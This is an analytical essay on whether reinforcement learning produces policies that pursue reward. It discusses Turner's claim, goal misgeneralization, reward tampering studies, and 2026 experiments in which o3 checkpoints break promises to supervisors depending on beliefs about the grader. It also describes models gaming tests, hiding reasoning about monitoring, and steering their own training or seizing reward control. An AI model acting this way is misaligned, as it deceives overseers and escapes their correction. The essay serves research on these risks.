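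Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a *reference frame*, their term for a set of choices that are each in some sense arbitrary. In their account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires making one of those choices first.

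In reinforcement learning, an update is something that happens to the agent if the boundary is drawn around the network, but something the agent does if the boundary is drawn around the training loop. Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. A frozen policy could be called adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, or fixed because it always responds to the same input in the same way. The frozen recurrent network in the bandit is both an unchanging function of everything that has happened so far and a system that finds out which arm is better.

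Goals are the hardest of the four to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, and one could describe it as having that goal.

I think this objection does defeat the claim that reinforcement learning simply is, or simply isn't, an agent.

 

Some answers are still better than others, because once someone has specified the system, its actions and the change to make, an experiment can settle whether the behaviour adapts. Dennett similarly argues that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts is an objective matter.

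Experiments also narrow down the possible goals. A mouse that goes to the right-hand corner every day might be after the cheese or the corner, or it might just have a habit of turning right. Moving the cheese shows whether the mouse is after the cheese. If it isn't, starting it from the opposite side of the maze shows whether it is after the corner or just turning right.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible guide. By that standard, the best frame depends on what one wants to predict. For someone who has downloaded a model and won't train it further, the system to study is the frozen policy. For a programmer whose editor may get a new checkpoint every five hours, it is the training loop, because a different policy may be editing the code tomorrow.

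## What this means for the claim that reward is not the policy's target

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* is narrower than the title. Whether a reward-pursuing training loop counts against it depends on exactly what he claimed about the trained policy.

### What Turner claimed in 2022

The essay denies that deep reinforcement learning produces agents that value reward for its own sake and above everything else. It also denies that reward is a utility function, a scale that ranks outcomes from worse to better. In Turner's view, reward changes a network but need not describe the goals the network develops.

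In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the learner doesn't plan with a model of its environment. He expects intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning to have some weaker values connected with reward. He also grants that reward can be an agent's target, but he doesn't think this is the default result.

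He defines a *reward optimizer* as a policy that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Suppose the mouse's maze has a button that records a reward of 1 even though the mouse has eaten nothing, and a piece of cheese that records no reward because its sensor is unplugged. A reward optimizer presses the button, while a mouse that pursues cheese goes to the cheese. The definition concerns only choices, so a policy can meet it without representing reward.

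Turner argues that an update reinforces the thinking that led to the action. If the mouse found the cheese by following a smell, the update strengthens smell-following. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the action. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and the robot eventually works out that the button causes its updates. He sees no reason for it to then seize the button, since training never reinforced a decision the robot made to get the button pressed.

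The claim that reward does not rank outcomes fits the policy better than the training loop. Expected return ranks policies, and the average policy-gradient update increases it, so for the loop reward works much like a score. A single reward only changes the policy's parameters, and even the direction of that change depends on the baseline.

### The selection argument

Selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that aims at it. Turner argues this in reply to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce policies that aim at high reward. By the same reasoning, people should aim at having as many descendants as possible, because evolution selected for genetic fitness, but they mostly don't.

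He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. Suppose the cheese is always in the top right corner. One policy seeks the corner, another seeks cheese and a third seeks reward. All three make the same moves and get the same returns, so the returns don't favour any of them. The policy that training produces then depends on which is easiest for the network to learn from its starting point.

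The tie breaks once the corner, the cheese and the reward don't always coincide during training. If the cheese is somewhere else in 2% of episodes, the corner-seeker averages 0.98 (ignoring discounting) and the other two average 1. If a faulty sensor also gives a reward for an empty dish in a further 1% of episodes that contain no cheese, only the reward-seeker collects it every time. So Turner's reply shows that the selection argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but it doesn't show that selection is neutral between aiming at the task and aiming at reward, which depends on how often the reward is wrong.

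### Four combinations of loop and policy

A loop pursues reward if its updates change the policy's behaviour when the source of reward changes. A policy pursues reward if its behaviour changes in that way while its parameters stay fixed. All four combinations exist:

| Does the loop pursue reward? | Does the policy? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A recurrent network that tracks swapping arms while its training continues |
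| Yes | No | A game-playing network that runs past the coin it earned reward for |
| No | Yes | A language model that learned to please graders by imitating examples |
| No | No | A mouse that learned to copy a fixed set of recorded routes |

Even in the first case, the loop and the policy can steer toward different outcomes. The recurrent network responds to the reward it receives as input. If someone fed it false readings, it would keep choosing whichever arm the readings favored, while updates computed from the true rewards would gradually train it to rely less on the readings.

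The language model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to act on behalf of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They kept the runs in which it did so, removed the instruction from them, and trained the model to imitate them. This training did not reward it for high scores. But when the researchers changed its beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred, with users preferring the opposite, its use of that style changed by 81 percentage points.

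So "the loop pursues reward, therefore the policy does" isn't a valid inference, and neither is the reverse.

### Running past the coin

The game-playing network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train feedforward networks on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The coin was worth 10 and was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the trained networks still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* because the skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

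The same thing happened in mazes. Networks that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the networks collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the networks routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which delayed their reward with no benefit.

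Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the networks go for it far more often, which largely fixed the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for a network to find coins anywhere. So the same loop can produce a network that seeks the coin or one that seeks the end of the level, depending on whether the difference ever affects reward in training.

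CoinRun is a limited test of Turner's claim. Even the networks that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they hadn't learned to ignore it entirely. More importantly, the experiments separate the coin from the end of the level, but not from the reward. A network that collects coins everywhere could be pursuing either coins or reward, and only a level where coins earn no reward would distinguish the two. These networks also saw only pixels and had no way to tamper with the reward. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that a reward-pursuing training loop can produce a policy with some other target, but weak evidence about what a network that understands its own training would pursue.

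*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training tolerates such policies. If only 1% of mazes have the cheese outside the corner, a corner-seeker averages 0.99, so training that stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average can't rule it out. The paper proposes judging a policy by the mazes where its return falls furthest below the best achievable. The corner-seeker falls short by 1 in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they are. The paper proves that training that comes close to minimizing this largest shortfall avoids the problem. In experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

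### The case for policies that do pursue reward

Gwern argues that Turner's claim fails even for the methods it covers, because a policy gradient can train a network that runs its own learning algorithm. His example is the recurrent network in the switching bandit. He also uses the evolution analogy against the claim, since evolution has no plans or model of the world but produced people who plan how to win at Go. So even if a learner doesn't represent reward, the policies it trains might still pursue it.

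Like that network, the policy would need memory, information about its rewards, and training in which the source of reward keeps changing. CoinRun had none of these. Large language models mostly have them, since their context serves as memory, test results often indicate how well they are doing, and their tasks vary widely. But the bandit has no task apart from getting reward, so it can't show whether such a network would choose reward over a task. Gwern doesn't claim that every policy will pursue reward. He thinks it depends on the network, the data and the amount of training.

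Paul Christiano objected more directly in the comments on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to do better than trying to complete the task, so he usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time.

This requires the reward to differ from the task during training, and the size of the difference affects the speed. Suppose a grader gets 5% of tasks wrong. A policy that does every task properly averages 0.95, and one that correctly predicts the grader averages 1. If the network mixes the two approaches, we can treat them as the arms of a bandit whose rewards differ by 0.05. With a softmax and α = 2, the average updates needed for grader-prediction to reach half of all attempts are:

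| Share of attempts that predict the grader at the start | Updates needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1,100 |
| 10% | about 130 |

If the grader made no mistakes, the two approaches would get the same reward and the share wouldn't change. *Physics of RL*, a recent essay, likewise treats reward-seeking reasoning as something reinforcement learning always has reason to favour, and examines which starting models and training set-ups actually produce it.

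Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano that exploration is incomplete. In the first few examples, reward and task completion may coincide, and the policy may come to like completing the task. If it is smart enough by then to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change that preference. Christiano thought this could work only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden thought Byrnes's story was plausible if reward and task completion differ only when an AI seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if they differ slightly all the time, as when a model can nearly always get a little more reward by working out what a human rater will like. Byrnes accepted this, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training, such as regularisation (a pressure toward simpler or smaller parameters),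 might still favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

Even a very capable planner may not aim at reward, although some people expect it to, regardless of which algorithm trained it. A planner has to evaluate the futures it imagines, and it usually does so with a learned estimate. AlphaZero's search, for instance, mostly judges positions by a network's prediction of who will win. The plan therefore aims at a high prediction, which matches high reward only where the prediction is accurate. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned high value to a location instead of the coin, so a planner that relied on that critic would have headed for the wrong place. For a planner to aim at reward in new situations, its estimates must stay accurate there, or it must know what reward is and care about it.

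### Turner's revision

In 2022, Turner asked why a network early in training would have any thoughts about reward. He said training could also reinforce thoughts about making a wall blue if they happened to precede a rewarded action, but nobody expects a network to have those thoughts. He admitted that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

He has since withdrawn that part of the argument. Developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, some of which is about reinforcement learning. The models therefore already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and updates can strengthen reasoning that uses it. This is like starting further down the table above, where starting at 1% instead of 0.01% cuts the number of updates about ninetyfold.

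Turner has two other reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act it out when they identify themselves as smart AIs. He also now thinks it is easy to direct a model toward a chosen goal, which could include reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by accident.

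### Gaming the task and tampering with the reward

Many people took cheating by recent language models as proof that Turner was wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. Composer's broken tool calls would be specification gaming at most.

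The line between gaming a task and tampering with reward isn't always clear. Suppose a developer asks a model to make a function faster, and the model changes the timer so that it always reads zero. The model has gamed the task if the timer is only an input to the reward function, but it has tampered with its reward if the timer is part of that function.

"Reward" can also refer to more than one number. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a policy that aims for a high number in the training logs. If the policy edits the log but not the reward used in the updates, the edit gives it no selection advantage. The selection pressure the paper describes therefore favours policies that raise the reward used in the updates, whichever number they treat as reward.

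Turner's main evidence on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it a chance to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary gives a higher figure, 45 of 32,768, which is still only about one in 700. A model that cared mainly about its reward would presumably have changed the function more often, if it noticed that it could. The result supports Turner's claim for that model, but models have since had much more reinforcement learning.

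Frequent tampering wouldn't show that a model is optimizing for reward, because ordinary updates can train tampering in as a habit. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1, and the grade is its reward. If its answers deserve 0.6, writing "1" gains it an extra 0.4 every time. Grades were inflated in the experiments, as this predicts. A policy gradient would push grades up whether or not the model thought about reward. To count as a reward optimizer, the model would have to make similar choices in many other settings.

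A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Turner notes that when a model writes that it should do something to get more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs reason in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Only the last possibility conflicts with his claim.

He has published conditions that would prove his prediction wrong. A system trained by standard reinforcement learning would have to choose a higher reward signal over doing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, when it can't have both. It can't have been instructed to maximise reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. This last condition is stricter than his 2022 definition of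 a reward optimizer, which doesn't mention tampering. A model that always did whatever its grader wanted, at the expense of the task, could therefore meet the definition without disproving the prediction.

A second prediction adds the condition that the behaviour must not come from stereotypes about AI. Researchers could show this by, for example, reproducing the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI.

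### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence so far concerns such models, which follow the grader without tampering. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents describing what graders reward and what OpenAI's leaders want, then trained copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leaders want honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences.

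They applied this to checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its coding task only by using it:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
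| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

In the last column, the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leaders wanted the task done. It kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant not completing the task. That is close to choosing reward over the task itself. A simple attachment to honesty can't explain the result, because the checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time under the opposite belief.

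Højmark and colleagues also measured coding style in 14 kinds of test, and found that the growing sensitivity was specific to the grader. When the documents set users against leaders, behaviour changed about as much late in training as early on. This suggests that late checkpoints don't just absorb documents better than early ones. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards that the models could get by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

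This is substantial evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy follow what it believes its grader wants. The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. And the evidence doesn't meet Turner's published conditions, because no reward signal was at risk.

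*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examined o3's written reasoning during the same training. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about how tasks were graded or monitored, even in a test where its reasoning got no longer overall. Successful cheating on the training tasks stayed very rare. Turner's revised account allows thoughts about reward to become more common like this while seldom leading to cheating, because updates can strengthen such thoughts whenever they come before an action that earns reward, including an honest one.

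Later safety training had uneven effects. The share of responses with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% on a test about falsifying logs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way on the log test or stopped writing it down. They also found the model's reasons for misbehaving hard to interpret, even from its full reasoning.

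Together, the 2026 results weaken Turner's claim as a forecast about language models. They show policies that put a lot of weight on satisfying the grader, the kind of value he expected to stay secondary. They don't yet show a policy that values the reward signal above everything else.

### When training continues after release

A training loop that pursues reward is compatible with Turner's claim. It does change how much comfort the claim offers.

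Suppose Turner is right that the trash-collecting robot aims at tidy rooms and not at reward. That is reassuring if its developers freeze its parameters, because a flaw in the reward can no longer change what it does. But suppose they keep training it in people's homes, with reward from a sensor that counts how often the bin's lid opens. Putting trash away yields a reward of 1 a minute, and flapping the lid yields 10. If the robot ever flaps the lid by accident, the next update makes flapping more likely, and after enough updates it may do little else. Training can therefore move the robot's behaviour towards higher reward even if no version of the robot aims at reward.

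The loop can do this only if the robot sometimes flaps the lid, and a policy with its own goals might avoid doing so. Turner argues that an intelligent trash-collecting AI would choose not to press its reward button, because it would foresee that the resulting updates would stop it from caring about trash. His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that such an AI would probably want control over the button anyway, to keep its values from changing. Pope considers this seeking power, not seeking reward.

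An AI that did this would be steering across updates, which the ordinary training loop doesn't do. The policy gradient wouldn't penalise it unless the effort lowered its reward in the same episode. So even a policy that doesn't care about reward could influence its future training. Turner's claim makes it less likely that an AI would take over its reward for the reward's sake, but doesn't change how likely it is that an AI would steer its own training.

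If some policies do pursue reward, continued training affects them differently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that it is unclear what such a policy would do after release if nothing rewarded it any more. It might act as though it were still in training. Developers might also keep training it on real work to keep it behaving well, which would give it a real reward to pursue. The length of an episode would then matter a great deal. A model that receives its reward after one short task has little time to do anything drastic to secure it. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, seizing control of the reward becomes more realistic.

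Redwood Research expects developers to notice a policy that cares only about reward in the current episode. They could give it real control over its own training in a sealed environment, tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. It would have little reason to hold back, since it wouldn't care about being withdrawn afterwards, though it might not believe the offer. But training against that test might teach the policy to distrust such offers, or might favour a policy that gives up reward now to stay in use, which would be much harder to detect.
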